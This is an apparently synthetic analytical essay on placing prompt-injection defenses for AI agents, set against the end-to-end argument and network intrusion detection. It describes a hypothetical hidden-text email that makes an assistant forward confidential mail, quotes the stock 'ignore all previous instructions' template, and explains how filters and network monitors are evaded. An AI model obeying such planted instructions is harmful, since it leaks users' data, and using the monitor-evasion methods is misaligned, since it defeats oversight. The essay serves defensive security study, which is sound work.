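# Where defenses against prompt injection belong: outside filters, the model's training, or both

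## AI agents, prompt injection and the places a defense can sit

A large language model is a program that predicts, piece by piece, what text is likely to follow the text it is given. An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks for a user with tools such as a browser, an email account or a command line. Most useful tasks involve reading content that strangers wrote. In a prompt injection attack, a third party plants instructions in that content so that the agent does something its user never asked for. Google (2025) lists emails, documents and calendar invitations among the usual places where such instructions are planted.

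Security engineers disagree about where defenses against prompt injection belong. Some put a separate program in front of the agent to screen what it reads. Others train the model to ignore planted instructions, or restrict what the agent can do regardless of what it has read. Many products combine these approaches. Network designers argued over a similar choice for forty years. Their best-known answer is the end-to-end argument of 1984, the principle that the middle of a network cannot completely perform a function that requires information only the endpoints have.

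### One email among eleven

Suppose a finance manager asks her email assistant to answer the meeting requests that came in today. The operator, the company that built the assistant on top of a language model, has already given it standing instructions about tone, double bookings and signatures. One of the eleven waiting messages, from an unknown sender, proposes a half-hour meeting on Thursday. Below the signature, white text on a white background contains instructions to search the mailbox for the word "confidential" and forward any matches to an outside address. The assistant receives these instructions as ordinary text, although the manager would see only a blank space.

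*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's work as a loop of six steps, two of them optional. The agent receives the operator's and the user's instructions. It may fetch background documents from a database and may write out some reasoning. Then it generates a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and its settings (here, "read inbox, today"). Ordinary software executes the call. The result is added as text to what the model has already taken in, and the loop starts again.

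On the second pass, the model's input includes the eleven emails. The model calls a tool to reply to ten of them. For the eleventh, if the attack works, it instead searches for "confidential" and then forwards what it finds. No software has malfunctioned, since the assistant already had permission to search and forward in case the manager might want either.

The trouble is that an agent keeps all its input in a single context, whereas conventional programs, as Wang and colleagues point out, have separate channels for different kinds of input. Software splits the agent's context into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and puts the operator's rules, the manager's sentence and the emails in one sequence. Separators mark where each part starts and stops, but they are tokens too. Training makes the model tend to give more weight to text after one separator than to text after another,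 but doesn't guarantee that it will. A programming language has a grammar that settles which characters are commands, but an agent's context has no comparable rule that lets the operator's sentences give commands and prevents an email from doing so. An attacker can also write in the operator's style.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Web developers have dealt with a similarly named attack, SQL injection, for nearly thirty years. SQL is the language in which programs query databases. A careless website builds its query by pasting a visitor's input into a command, such as `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = 'Smith'`. A visitor who enters `x' OR '1'='1` instead of a name closes the quotation mark early and adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns everybody's orders. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the command with a blank for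 the visitor's text, and the database works out the command's structure before filling the blank, so the text cannot become part of the command, whatever it contains.

The resemblance to SQL injection misleads people, according to David C in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025. A database engine handles commands and data differently, so a developer can keep them apart. Inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'", with no separate place for data. David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that somebody with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Developers can usually fix an ordinary one, but David C thinks nobody may ever fully fix this flaw in a language model, and advises designers to reduce the chance of a successful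 attack and the damage it can do. Gavish (2026), who writes as a defender of a real email assistant in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, also rejects the idea that engineers will solve the problem once and move on.

According to the argument, current models cannot provide the kind of guarantee that a parameterised query gives. Only measurement can show how rare training can make the failures.

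Perfect labels on every token would not remove a second difficulty, which is that agents often *should* follow instructions they come across. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, give the example of tool documentation, which has to change an agent's behavior if the agent is to learn the tool. The manager's inbox is full of such instructions. "Please suggest two times and copy in my secretary" comes from a stranger, and acting on requests like this is the job she gave the agent. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish a legitimate adjustment from an attack by where the instruction came from and how far it changes the task. Suggesting two times falls within what the manager asked for, and forwarding confidential mail does not, but a defense that doesn't have access to her request has no good way to tell the two apart.

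Jailbreaking is a different attack, although the techniques overlap. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get the model to produce something its developer forbids. Some researchers call jailbreaks "direct" prompt injection and the planted kind "indirect", while *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) uses one term for both. The distinction matters a good deal for where to place a defense. Asking a jailbreaker to confirm an action would be pointless, but the finance manager is on the defenders' side. She has stated a task against which software can compare the agent's actions, and she can answer when asked to confirm one.

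### Attacks outside the laboratory

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) report the largest count so far in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of one month's Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for nearly 4,000 telltale phrases, reviewed the matches partly by hand, and added results from two services that scan internet-facing servers. They confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. About 70% of the injections were in parts of the page that browsers do not display.

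Most of the injections in the web archive had purposes other than theft. Site operators had placed about 80% of them, many to protect content from AI crawlers or to expose the crawlers. The most common template is an order to ignore all previous instructions and return random numbers. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials on 13 models. Compliance was highest, at 8%, for smaller models that received a page as plain text, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page's structure was kept.

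Google scanned the same archive and reported in April 2026 finding mainly pranks, search-engine promotion and attempts to deter crawlers. The few injections meant to steal data or delete files looked like experiments by individual site authors. Still, the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The scan left out most social media, and a web archive contains no private email.

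The finance manager's problem has close counterparts in email. Sublime Security's *Prompt injection* page lists, under 26 October 2026, an invoice-fraud campaign with an injection aimed at email agents. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes the messages as invoices of around $88,000, typically addressed to financial controllers, with the instruction in one-pixel white type and encoded in Unicode characters that do not display. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported the same month that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails built to manipulate both people and AI assistants. According to *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026), another security company, Proofpoint, found in July that criminals were advertising injection tools from about $150 a month, but had not established that anyone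 was exploiting them widely.

How worried to be is therefore partly a matter of judgment, as the best-known ranking shows. OWASP (2026), a nonprofit that publishes ranked lists of software risks, drew on thousands of real incidents for its latest list on language-model applications. Prompt injection came first for the third year in a row, but it would have missed the top ten on raw incident counts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP's explanation is that security teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach the public record. That may be right, but the count would also be low if few capable attackers had tried yet, and Google's scan suggests this is so for the web. The ranking also includes jailbreaks, because OWASP's definition of prompt injection covers input from the user.

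### Five places on the path

A defense could intervene at five points between the malicious email's arrival and the loss of the confidential mail. The times in the table are rough orders of magnitude.

| Place | Information available there | Who controls it | Time to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| External filter on input | The incoming email, often without the user's request | The operator or a security vendor | Minutes for a rule, days for a retrained classifier |
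| The model's weights | The whole context: standing instructions, request, all emails | The model's developer | Weeks or months |
| Action check | The proposed tool call, plus the request if the designer passes it along | The operator or the user's employer | Minutes to hours |
| External filter on output | The text about to leave the system | The operator or a security vendor | Minutes for a rule, days for a retrained classifier |
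| The user's confirmation | Whatever the screen displays, plus what the user knows of her own affairs | The operator decides when to ask, the user decides the answer | Hours or days for the dialog box, much longer for the user's habits |

An external input filter could catch the white-on-white text, but catching the wording is harder. David C warns against lists of forbidden phrases because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. A filter that uses a language model to judge meaning handles paraphrases better, but attackers can target it too. Sublime Security's *Prompt injection attacks don't look like what you're seeing in social media* describes an attacker who padded a phishing email with text from a legitimate newsletter so that an AI-based filter would classify it as harmless. Sublime's own product flagged the email based on other signals. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues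 grant that a filter makes attacks harder, since the attacker has to fool two systems, but they say it doesn't guarantee protection.

Training the model itself to resist injection, or model hardening, has the great advantage of putting the defense where the manager's request and the stranger's instruction are both present. However, it only makes a successful attack less likely, and an operator who rents a model from another company usually cannot retrain it. The operator can at least mark the emails as data in the prompt, which David C counts among the techniques that make attacks harder without stopping them.

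An action check applies to what the agent is about to do, regardless of how the email is worded. A rule against forwarding mail outside the company would therefore stop the attack on the finance manager. But the attacker also sent a meeting request, and the manager asked for replies to meeting requests. If the injection gets the assistant to paste confidential text into its reply, a check on tools and recipients will let the message through. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in a design where the agent fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. An injection cannot add a call to that list, but it can still change the body of an email.

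David C cites a stricter rule: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The rule came out of a discussion between Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, and Baibhav Bista. Taken literally, it would mean that the assistant lost access to the manager's calendar as soon as it opened a stranger's email, and so could not answer the meeting request. The right permissions depend on the task, and Christodorescu and colleagues regard deriving them automatically from a sentence of ordinary English as an open research problem.

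An output filter might catch the confidential passage in the reply, particularly if it appears word for word, but a paraphrase is more likely to get through. The remaining check is the manager, who knows things that no software on the path does, such as whether she has ever dealt with this sender. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. An assistant that often stops for permission also saves her less work.

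### Counting successes and false alarms

Researchers compare defenses mainly by two numbers. Attack success rate is the share of attacks, or of test scenarios, in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. False positive rate is the share of harmless items that a filter flags.

Suppose a company's assistants receive 10,000 emails in a week, 10 of which carry injections. With no filter, the model follows 2 of the 10, an attack success rate of 20%. The company then installs a filter that catches 9 of the 10 injections and has a false positive rate of 1%. One injection still reaches the model, which has a 20% chance of following it, so the attack success rate drops to 2%. This assumes that injections that get past the filter are no more likely than others to work on the model, which may well be false. The filter also flags about 100 of the 9,990 harmless emails, so about eleven in twelve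 of its alarms are false.

When prompt injections are rare, even an accurate detector can produce more false alarms than correct detections. The phrase search by Khodayari and colleagues flagged 20,350 of the 1.2 billion pages in the web archive, and review confirmed 9,676 of them. The search wrongly flagged fewer than one in 100,000 harmless pages, but more than half of the pages it flagged were false alarms.

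The 2% figure also describes only a single message, and an attacker can send many. If every try had an independent 2% chance of success, 50 tries would give 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about a 64% chance of at least one success. Sending the identical email 50 times would probably do worse than that, but an adaptive attack, in which the attacker learns from each failure and adjusts to the particular defense, would do better. Willison concludes that a filter that catches 99% of attacks is "effectively worthless" in security. Christodorescu and colleagues make the same point about a checker that is right 99% of the time, because the attacker looks for the remaining 1%.

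Willison's verdict is too harsh for fraudsters who send one message to a million inboxes and move on, but it is fairer for an attacker who wants this particular manager's mail. David C hopes that defenders will notice failed attempts in their logs, but an attacker who can open an account with the same assistant can rehearse there, where the manager's company can't see the failures. The same system has an attack success rate of 2% when counted by message and 64% when counted by attacker, with fifty tries each.

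## Careful file transfer: the end-to-end argument and what it implies for agents

Retrying helps whichever side can tell that an attempt has failed. In the file transfer example that gave network designers the end-to-end argument, that side is the defender, but with an email assistant it may be the attacker.

In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) consider how a program can move a file from computer A's disk to computer B's without damage. Half of the program runs on each computer. The half on A has the file system read the file in fixed-size blocks and passes them to A's communication software, which splits them into packets, the small units that a network carries separately. The network moves the packets to B, where communication software unpacks them and passes the data to the other half of the program, which has B's file system write the file to disk.

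The paper lists five threats to this transfer. A's disk may return wrong data because the hardware is failing. Software on either machine may make a mistake while copying the data. A processor or memory chip on either machine may have a momentary fault during the copying. The network may lose, alter or duplicate packets. Either computer may crash partway through.

Saltzer and colleagues think it isn't worth reinforcing every step of a file transfer with duplicate copies, timeouts and error-detecting codes. Protecting against software mistakes would require correct software, which is hard to write, and the programmer who writes the transfer program doesn't write all of the software involved. Doing everything three times is also wasteful if failures are rare.

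They propose a single check at the end. A stores the file with a checksum, a short number computed from the contents so that almost any change to them changes the number. After B writes the file, it reads the copy back from its own disk, recomputes the checksum and sends the result to A. If the two numbers match, the program declares the transfer complete; otherwise, it starts over. Because B reads the file back from disk, the check covers damage from any of the five threats, including a faulty write at the last step.

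Even if the network guaranteed perfect delivery, four of the five threats would remain. The transfer program would still need its checksum, which also catches delivery errors, so it wouldn't need the guarantee. Saltzer and colleagues argue more generally that some functions can be complete and correct "only with the knowledge and help of the application standing at the end points", so the network cannot provide them by itself.

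MIT learned this from a faulty gateway, a computer that passes packets from one network to the next. Gateways connected several local networks there, and each hop between gateways had its own checksum. Programmers knew about the checksum and assumed that the network was reliable, but the checksum didn't protect data while it was in a gateway's memory. The faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes it copied from its input buffer to its output buffer. At that rate, a 20,000-byte file would pick up one swap in fifty trips on average. The checksums didn't catch the swaps because each packet was checked before it was damaged, and the checksum for the next hop was computed from the damaged copy. The source files of an operating system passed through the gateway repeatedly, and the owners of the corrupted ones had to repair them by hand from old listings.

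### When partial help pays

Saltzer and colleagues think the network should still make some effort to be reliable. They imagine one that loses one message in a hundred. Their paper gives no file sizes, so the ones here are illustrative. A file sent as 100 messages arrives whole with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the program needs about 2.7 attempts on average. A file sent as 1,000 messages arrives whole about once in 23,000 attempts, so in practice the transfer would never succeed.

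If the network resends each lost packet just once, a packet is lost only when both copies are, or about once in 10,000 times. The 1,000-packet file now arrives whole about 90% of the time. The network still can't guarantee delivery, but a transfer that almost always failed now usually succeeds. "End-to-End Arguments in System Design" therefore treats how much reliability to build into the network as a question of performance, since the correctness of the result doesn't depend on it.

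"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes two drawbacks of adding features to the network. Every application on the network bears the overhead of those features, including applications that don't need them. The network also tends to have less information than the application, so it may do the same job less efficiently. The transfer program could, for instance, do its own early checking by comparing checksums for the part of the file received so far. The end-to-end argument doesn't determine which layer should do this early checking.

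### A second layer of encryption, and a telephone call

Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* that people often summarize the argument as "keep the network dumb". Two passages in the 1984 paper don't fit that summary, and both matter for agents.

Saltzer and colleagues give three reasons why applications should encrypt their own data. If the network did it, users would have to trust the network with the keys, the data would be readable on the destination computer before it reached the right program, and that program would still have to check that the message was authentic. The worry about keys returned decades later with products that intercept encrypted web traffic.

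But Saltzer and colleagues also give a good reason for the network to encrypt everything too. A user or program might misbehave and deliberately send out information that should stay inside, and network encryption keeps outsiders from reading it. This layer can be crude, with one key shared by every computer, because it doesn't have to tell users apart. They call the two kinds of encryption complementary and say that neither can fully do the other's job. Here the network protects people against a program at the endpoint. An email assistant under an attacker's influence is much closer to this case than to the file transfer.

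The other passage, under the heading "Identifying the ends", compares a live telephone call with a recorded voice message. Requiring the network to deliver every packet perfectly harms a live call, because waiting for a damaged packet to be resent disrupts the conversation more than a burst of noise would. A listener who misses a word can ask the speaker to repeat it. When the speech is being recorded in a voice mailbox, a short delay does no harm, and accuracy matters more because the recipient won't be able to ask. "End-to-End Arguments in System Design" concludes that the argument is a guideline, not an absolute rule, and that designers must carefully identify the end points it applies to.

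### The premises applied to an email assistant

Two papers from 2026 apply the end-to-end argument to AI agents. Tran and colleagues use it to decide who should control the data that leaves an agent. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) uses it to decide what a network of cooperating agents can guarantee about the answers they exchange. Neither paper tests the 1984 premises one at a time against prompt injection, so the comparison below is an extrapolation from the original argument.

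The end-to-end argument applies to functions that depend on knowledge at the endpoints. Recognizing an injection is such a function because it depends on what the finance manager asked for. An emailed request to send a signed contract to a supplier's lawyers is legitimate if she wanted the paperwork completed, but not if she wanted a summary of her mail. A filter that has access only to the email must treat both cases the same way, so it gets one wrong.

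Saltzer and colleagues describe a similar limit on detecting duplicate messages. When a user gets no response and logs in again, the network handles the two attempts as separate messages, and only the application can identify them as the same request.

The operator could pass the manager's request to the filter along with the email. This weakens the premise, since a filter can use a sentence of English more easily than a 1984 network could use an application's purposes. But the filter would then have to work out what the request permits, which is the same difficult judgment the agent has to make. It would also lack whatever the manager knows but didn't type.

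The argument also assumes that the endpoint can do the job completely, and here the comparison with agents fails. Moors (2002), in *A critical review of “End-to-end arguments in system design”*, objects that even a checksum is never quite complete, because a damaged file may happen to produce the right number. For random damage and a good 32-bit checksum, however, this happens only about once in four billion times. The check is so reliable because A already has the original file and its checksum. The assistant has no stored value that represents what the manager would approve of, so it has to judge from material that includes the attacker's text.

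*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that if a model can produce any string of text, an exact guard on its output exists if and only if the set of forbidden outputs is decidable, meaning that some program can always determine whether a given output belongs to the set. A guard that is itself a language model faces the same limit. A rule against sending mail outside the company's domain is easily decidable. The theorem doesn't apply to a rule like "Do nothing the manager would not want", because nobody has specified which outputs it forbids. The paper does not rule out guards that are useful but imperfect.

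The end-to-end argument therefore shows that a filter that lacks access to the manager's request is incomplete, but it does not show that training the model is sufficient. The argument makes the network's guarantee of delivery nearly redundant, but it does not make the filter redundant.

Suppose a network damages one file in ten and the final checksum misses one damaged file in four billion. Unnoticed damage then affects about one transfer in 40 billion. Reducing the network's damage by 90% would make that one in 400 billion, and no user would notice the difference. But a filter that cuts an assistant's attack success rate by the same 90%, from 20% to 2%, matters a great deal, because no near-perfect check comes after it.

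The threats in the file transfer are also accidental. A faulty gateway swaps bytes at the same rate whichever checksum the programmers choose, but a fraudster whose email fails can write another. End-to-end checks can still work against an attacker, since cryptographic checksums can reveal deliberate changes to a file. An attacker is much more dangerous when the check is a judgment they can study and influence.

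When a file transfer fails its checksum, retrying takes little effort and will probably work. But rerunning an assistant on the same inbox gives the same injection another chance to succeed.

The transfer program can also wait until the end to check, because nobody relies on B's copy until the program declares the transfer complete. The manager, however, can't recall mail once the agent has forwarded it. Someone who watches an agent work is like the telephone listener and can interrupt when something sounds wrong. The manager reads the results in the afternoon, so she is more like the owner of the voice mailbox and needs the check to happen before the agent acts. This is one reason designers put checks on an agent's tool calls.

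### Endpoints that nobody should trust

In the file transfer, A wants to send the file and B wants to receive it. *Rethinking the design of the Internet* (Blumenthal and Clark, 2001) pointed out that the original examples all assume this kind of cooperation, and that people on the internet had less and less reason to expect it. (Clark had also co-written the 1984 paper.) Untrustworthy endpoints were attacking other machines and sending spam, and the obvious remedies seemed to require more machinery in the middle of the network.

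Spam shows why the choice of endpoint matters. The person, rather than the mail software, is the one who doesn't want it, so a strict end-to-end design would have the software accept spam and leave the reader to delete it. Blumenthal and Clark note that readers resent the time this takes, which led people to propose filters elsewhere in the network. The strict design would work far worse for injections. Spam does little harm before a human deletes it, but an assistant can act on an injected instruction before the manager has seen the email.

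Blumenthal and Clark also described a growing suspicion that consumers' own software was secretly passing information about them to marketers. They didn't think any of this refuted the end-to-end argument. In their view, the argument had always been about requirements that endpoints can meet, and it doesn't apply to those that only the network can meet.

Moors went further and argued that trust should decide where a function goes. Moors observed that most programs don't follow the 1984 advice, even when they transfer files. They leave the checking to TCP, the software that provides reliable delivery between computers on the internet. TCP runs on the destination computer but finishes its work before the file reaches the disk, so it isn't the end in the 1984 sense. Programmers accept this because writing their own checks takes a lot of work and errors inside a computer are rare enough that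 they trust the machine. According to Moors, designers should ask who is responsible for a function and how far that party can trust others to perform it.

By this standard, Moors wanted to take congestion control away from the endpoints. Congestion control slows senders down when traffic exceeds a network's capacity. Moors argued that the network is responsible for the problem and has no reason to trust commercial endpoints to hold back for the common good. Endpoints still do most of this work today, so the danger was less pressing than Moors supposed, but the criterion is still useful. If the assistant leaks confidential mail, the manager's company bears the loss, so the company has reason to keep some check under its own control, however well the developer has trained the model.

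Moors also noted that local checks can help identify which component failed, whereas a failed end-to-end check often shows only that something went wrong. If confidential mail leaks, a filter's log might help investigators trace the leak to the eleventh email.

Clark and Blumenthal (2011), in *The End-to-End Argument and Application Design*, restated the principle in terms of trust. In their "trust-to-trust" version, a function belongs with an application "standing at a point where it can be trusted to do its job". The application's users decide which points those are, and they may choose their own computers or delegate the function to a server elsewhere. A mail filter in the middle of the network is consistent with this version if the recipient chose it.

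They give several reasons why people might choose such a filter. An intermediary can compare mail going to many recipients, and it saves the user effort. It can also stop a virus that would infect the user's machine before the virus checker there could detect it. Two of these reasons also apply to agents. A security company may recognize an injection because the same hidden text has turned up in thousands of inboxes, which no single assistant could know. And an assistant has to read an email to judge it, and reading exposes it to the attack. An outside filter is exposed too if it uses a language model, but it doesn't need access to the mailbox or permission to send anything.

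Clark and Blumenthal call it "the ultimate insult" when people can no longer trust their own computers. They consider this a more fundamental threat to the end-to-end argument than any server in the middle. Prompt injection creates a version of this problem, because the component with the best information about what the manager wants is also the one an attacker can turn against her.

Their revision suits agents better than the original but gives less definite answers. In the 1984 version, the placement of a function depends on where the necessary knowledge is, which is often clear. The 2011 version makes placement depend on whom to trust, and no component deserves complete trust to handle prompt injection. Discussing the limits of their extension, Clark and Blumenthal say there is no reason to believe that the original reasoning about unreliable networks makes sense for placing functions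 within an application, where a preference for third-party services might be better.

### Which component is the end?

Clark and Blumenthal show how hard it can be to identify the end with the example of a woman in St. Louis who wants to copy a file from a computer in San Francisco to one in Boston. She has each machine compute a checksum and compares the results herself. The two computers are the ends of the transfer, but they are only her agents. Her method works only if both machines report truthfully. If the Boston machine deliberately corrupts the file and reports the checksum of the correct version, she may never find out.

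An email assistant offers four candidates: the model, the application around it, the user and the service on which the agent acts.

The model has the most information in one place when it decides what to do. But its developer trained it months earlier to serve thousands of applications, without knowing what each one would need. In that respect, training is like a network feature, which designers also have to build before they know how it will be used.

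The software company Red Hat makes a related objection in *Beyond guardrails* (2026). Developers can train a model to give some sources of text priority over others, but this locks in the ranking and the logic for applying it before anyone builds a particular application. Red Hat argues that the architects of an agentic system, rather than the trainers of the underlying model, should decide how much to trust each piece of data. For example, a stranger's email should have a little authority over a scheduling assistant and none over a program that sorts evidence for a fraud investigation.

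Red Hat still wants the model to take part in the defense. It favors techniques in which the application marks each stretch of text as instruction or data, and the model has a structural way to represent the difference. This division of labor seems sensible, but labeling a whole email doesn't determine which of the stranger's requests the manager's assistant should act on, so the defense still depends partly on the model's judgment.

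The Berkman Klein Center's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) summarizes Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's broader argument against relying on the model. They compare building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things. This comparison fits jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker, better than injections. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some interventions make sense in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket rules against either are unhelpful.

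In one respect, the application, meaning the conventional software that runs the agent's loop, is a better candidate for the end than the model. It can store the manager's request separately, where no email can alter it, and it can hold a tool call until a check has run. But it cannot interpret the request without help from a model. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* places the ends at the application and, ultimately, its human owners. A layer between agents can screen them and track their reputations, but it cannot ensure that an answer is correct, because it doesn't have the ground truth. The paper is more about unreliable agents than hostile text, but its reasoning also applies to injections, because only the manager knows for certain what she meant.

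If she is the end, a pure end-to-end design would have her approve everything the assistant does, which would save her little work. Moors makes the same point about file transfers, where system designers generally don't want to make a human solely responsible for the menial task of checking integrity. In practice she has to delegate, as Clark and Blumenthal's users do, and save her attention for the few actions that could do serious damage.

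There is also a case for putting defenses in the service that carries out the action. Saltzer and colleagues note that the early ARPANET confirmed the delivery of every message, but this was of little use to applications because it didn't show whether the computer at the other end had acted on the message. Only the program there could confirm that. They also mention that banks audit their accounts, which can catch a withdrawal from the wrong account as well as errors in the underlying data system. A bank that receives a payment order from an agent could likewise apply a limit or delay a first payment to a new recipient. If it enforces these rules with conventional software, no wording in an email can change them. But the order arrives with the customer's own credentials, and the bank doesn't know what she asked her agent to do.

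The choice among these candidates depends on the function, as it did for the two layers of encryption in 1984. Deciding whether an instruction is legitimate requires knowing the manager's purposes, while keeping confidential data inside the company requires a component that the attacker's text cannot take over. Tran and colleagues address the second function. They argue that the agent itself is the relevant endpoint for controlling outgoing data, and that a manipulable agent cannot reliably block its own leaks. They would place a separate program, called a sidecar, beside each agent to intercept all its requests and messages. The sidecar could allow, redact or refuse each one, or ask the user, following policies the agent cannot change.

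Tran and colleagues apply the 1984 argument faithfully, because they consider whether the endpoint can do the job before moving it elsewhere. But they go too far when they say that control outside the agent leaves no part of the job for anyone else. Fixed rules can stop the assistant from contacting an unapproved address, but, as they acknowledge, not from sending too much information to an approved one. To prevent that, the sidecar has to evaluate the context, and an attacker may manipulate the context that the agent supplies. The proposal is also a reference design, with no measurements of how often it would stop an attack.

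Tran and colleagues expect inspecting incoming content to be much harder. A malicious sender can avoid any channel the sidecar can inspect, and the information needed to enforce a policy has to come from the sender, who may hide or fake it. They suggest relying on verifiable labels that senders attach under a prior agreement. That could work between companies that do business regularly, but the stranger who writes to the finance manager about a meeting on Thursday has no such agreement.

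## Deep packet inspection: why a monitor and its target can read the same data differently

Network operators have inspected strangers' traffic since the 1990s without needing their cooperation. They use deep packet inspection, which reads the contents of packets in transit as well as their addresses. A network intrusion detection system is a monitor that receives a copy of every packet crossing some point in the network, inspects the contents, and alerts an administrator when they match a known attack.

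### How a monitor rebuilds a conversation

Most commercial monitors of the 1990s searched for signatures, patterns characteristic of particular attacks. Attackers at the time were breaking into web servers through a faulty script called phf. A request to run the script contained the text `GET /cgi-bin/phf?`, so a monitor could detect the attack by searching for "phf".

The request may arrive in several packets and out of order, so the monitor has to reassemble it before searching it. If a router has split a packet into fragments, the monitor joins them using a position marker in each one. It groups packets into connections by their addresses and port numbers, which identify the programs at each end. TCP numbers the data it sends, and the monitor uses these numbers to put the contents in order. It usually gets the starting number from the exchange that opens the connection. When the connection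 closes, the monitor deletes its record of it to free memory.

The target computer does the same work, but the sender will resend anything the target misses, whereas the monitor can't ask for a second copy. In *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, Ptacek and Newsham (1998) describe the monitor's job as prediction, because it has to work out from the packets alone how another machine will treat them. For instance, a target that has run out of memory discards packets, and the monitor has no easy way to know.

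### A message that reads "nice" or "root"

This toy example is adapted from *Network Intrusion Detection* (Handley, Paxson and Kreibich, 2001). Suppose a monitor raises an alarm when it sees the word "root", the name of the administrator's account on Unix computers. An attacker sends n, i, c and e in four packets numbered 1 to 4, then r, o, o and t in four more packets with the same numbers. The monitor keeps the first letter it receives for each number, so it reconstructs "nice". The attacker has three ways to make the target reconstruct "root" instead.

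One method is to exploit how the target handles overlapping data. The attacker holds back an earlier packet, so the target is still assembling the text when both sets of letters arrive. Some operating systems keep the first version of a letter and others keep the second. Ptacek and Newsham found that Windows NT 4.0 always kept the older data, while Linux sometimes kept the newer. Solaris 2.6 always kept the older data when fragments overlapped, but not when TCP segments did.

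The attacker can also use short-lived packets. Every packet carries a counter, called time to live, that each router reduces by one. A router discards the packet when the counter reaches zero. If the target is two routers beyond the monitor, the attacker can set the counter on the "nice" packets high enough to pass the monitor but too low to reach the target.

The attacker can also send the "nice" packets with wrong checksums. The target discards them as damaged, but a monitor that doesn't verify checksums keeps them.

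Ptacek and Newsham call it insertion when a monitor accepts a packet that the target rejects or never receives, and evasion when the target accepts a packet that the monitor rejects. A monitor that wrongly skips parts of the phf request might be left with `GET /gin/f`, which matches no signature. Making the monitor stricter reduces insertion but makes evasion easier.

Making the monitor verify checksums is simple. Resolving overlaps correctly is harder, because the monitor must know which operating system the target runs. To tell whether short-lived packets reach the target, it must also know the layout of the network. The end-to-end argument concerned functions that need the endpoint's knowledge, and in this case even working out which letters the message contains requires that knowledge.

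### Four products and one old attack

Ptacek and Newsham tested four popular products: Internet Security Systems' RealSecure, WheelGroup's NetRanger, AbirNet's SessionWall-3, and Network Flight Recorder's NFR, a general monitoring engine that customers could program to detect intrusions. They sent the phf request to a computer running FreeBSD 2.2, varied how the packets carried it, and recorded which products raised an alarm.

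All four products detected the request when it arrived whole or one character at a time in the right order. None detected it when its packets were fragmented, even if the fragments arrived in order. An attacker who fragmented every packet could therefore evade all four.

RealSecure and NFR accepted packets with wrong IP or TCP checksums, and NetRanger accepted packets with wrong TCP checksums. SessionWall-3 rejected both kinds, but it ignored text in the packet that opens a connection, even though the FreeBSD machine accepted that text. Ptacek and Newsham could run only some of their tests on NetRanger, using another organization's copy over the internet. They warned against scoring the systems by how many tests they failed, because a single bug could cause many failures.

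The ambiguities are better evidence of the limits of monitoring than the fragmentation failures, which were ordinary omissions that vendors could fix. More careful programming of the monitor cannot resolve the ambiguities, because the monitor lacks information about how its target will read the data.

Ptacek and Newsham also worried about monitors that act on their own alarms. NetRanger, one such monitor, could make a router block an address that seemed to be the source of an attack. An attacker could forge attack packets that appeared to come from an important server, and the router would cut the network off from that server.

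### Rewriting the traffic

Handley and colleagues considered several remedies. Running the detector on every target computer would remove the ambiguity, but a site could then no longer cover all its machines with a few monitors. A monitor could instead follow every possible reading. In the toy example, two candidates for each of four letters give 16 readings. Twenty such letters would give more than a million, so an attacker could quickly overwhelm the monitor.

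They proposed a traffic normalizer, a middlebox that rewrites incoming traffic so that only one reading is left. A middlebox is a device between the endpoints that inspects, changes or blocks traffic rather than only forwarding it. In the toy example, the normalizer stores the first version of each letter and replaces any conflicting later version with it, so the monitor and the target both get "nice" and the attack fails. If the attacker sends "root" first, both get "root" and the monitor raises an alarm. The normalizer also discards packets with wrong checksums and raises low time-to-live counters so that packets reach the target.

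Handley and colleagues went through the headers of the main internet protocols field by field and identified 73 such corrections. Their program, norm, performed 54 of them. When moving packets from one part of memory to another, it processed about 100,000 packets a second on a PC that cost under $1,000. They concluded that a version built into the operating system could keep up with a 100-megabit link in both directions.

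The corrections have side effects. Raising time-to-live counters breaks traceroute, a diagnostic tool that maps a route by sending packets that expire along the way. Raising them could also let packets circulate forever in a routing loop. A normalizer that restarts in the middle of a connection has missed the opening exchange, where the two ends agree how to interpret later fields. To avoid one resulting ambiguity, it may have to forbid an option that fast long-distance connections need for good performance.

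A normalizer also has to store fragments and unconfirmed data, and attackers can try to fill its memory. When a passive monitor fails, traffic continues without inspection. A normalizer that fails can block traffic instead, but then an attacker who overloads it may cut off legitimate users. Handley and colleagues left each site to choose how much to normalize, and warned that people tend to undervalue the long-term benefit of leaving the endpoints' protocols intact.

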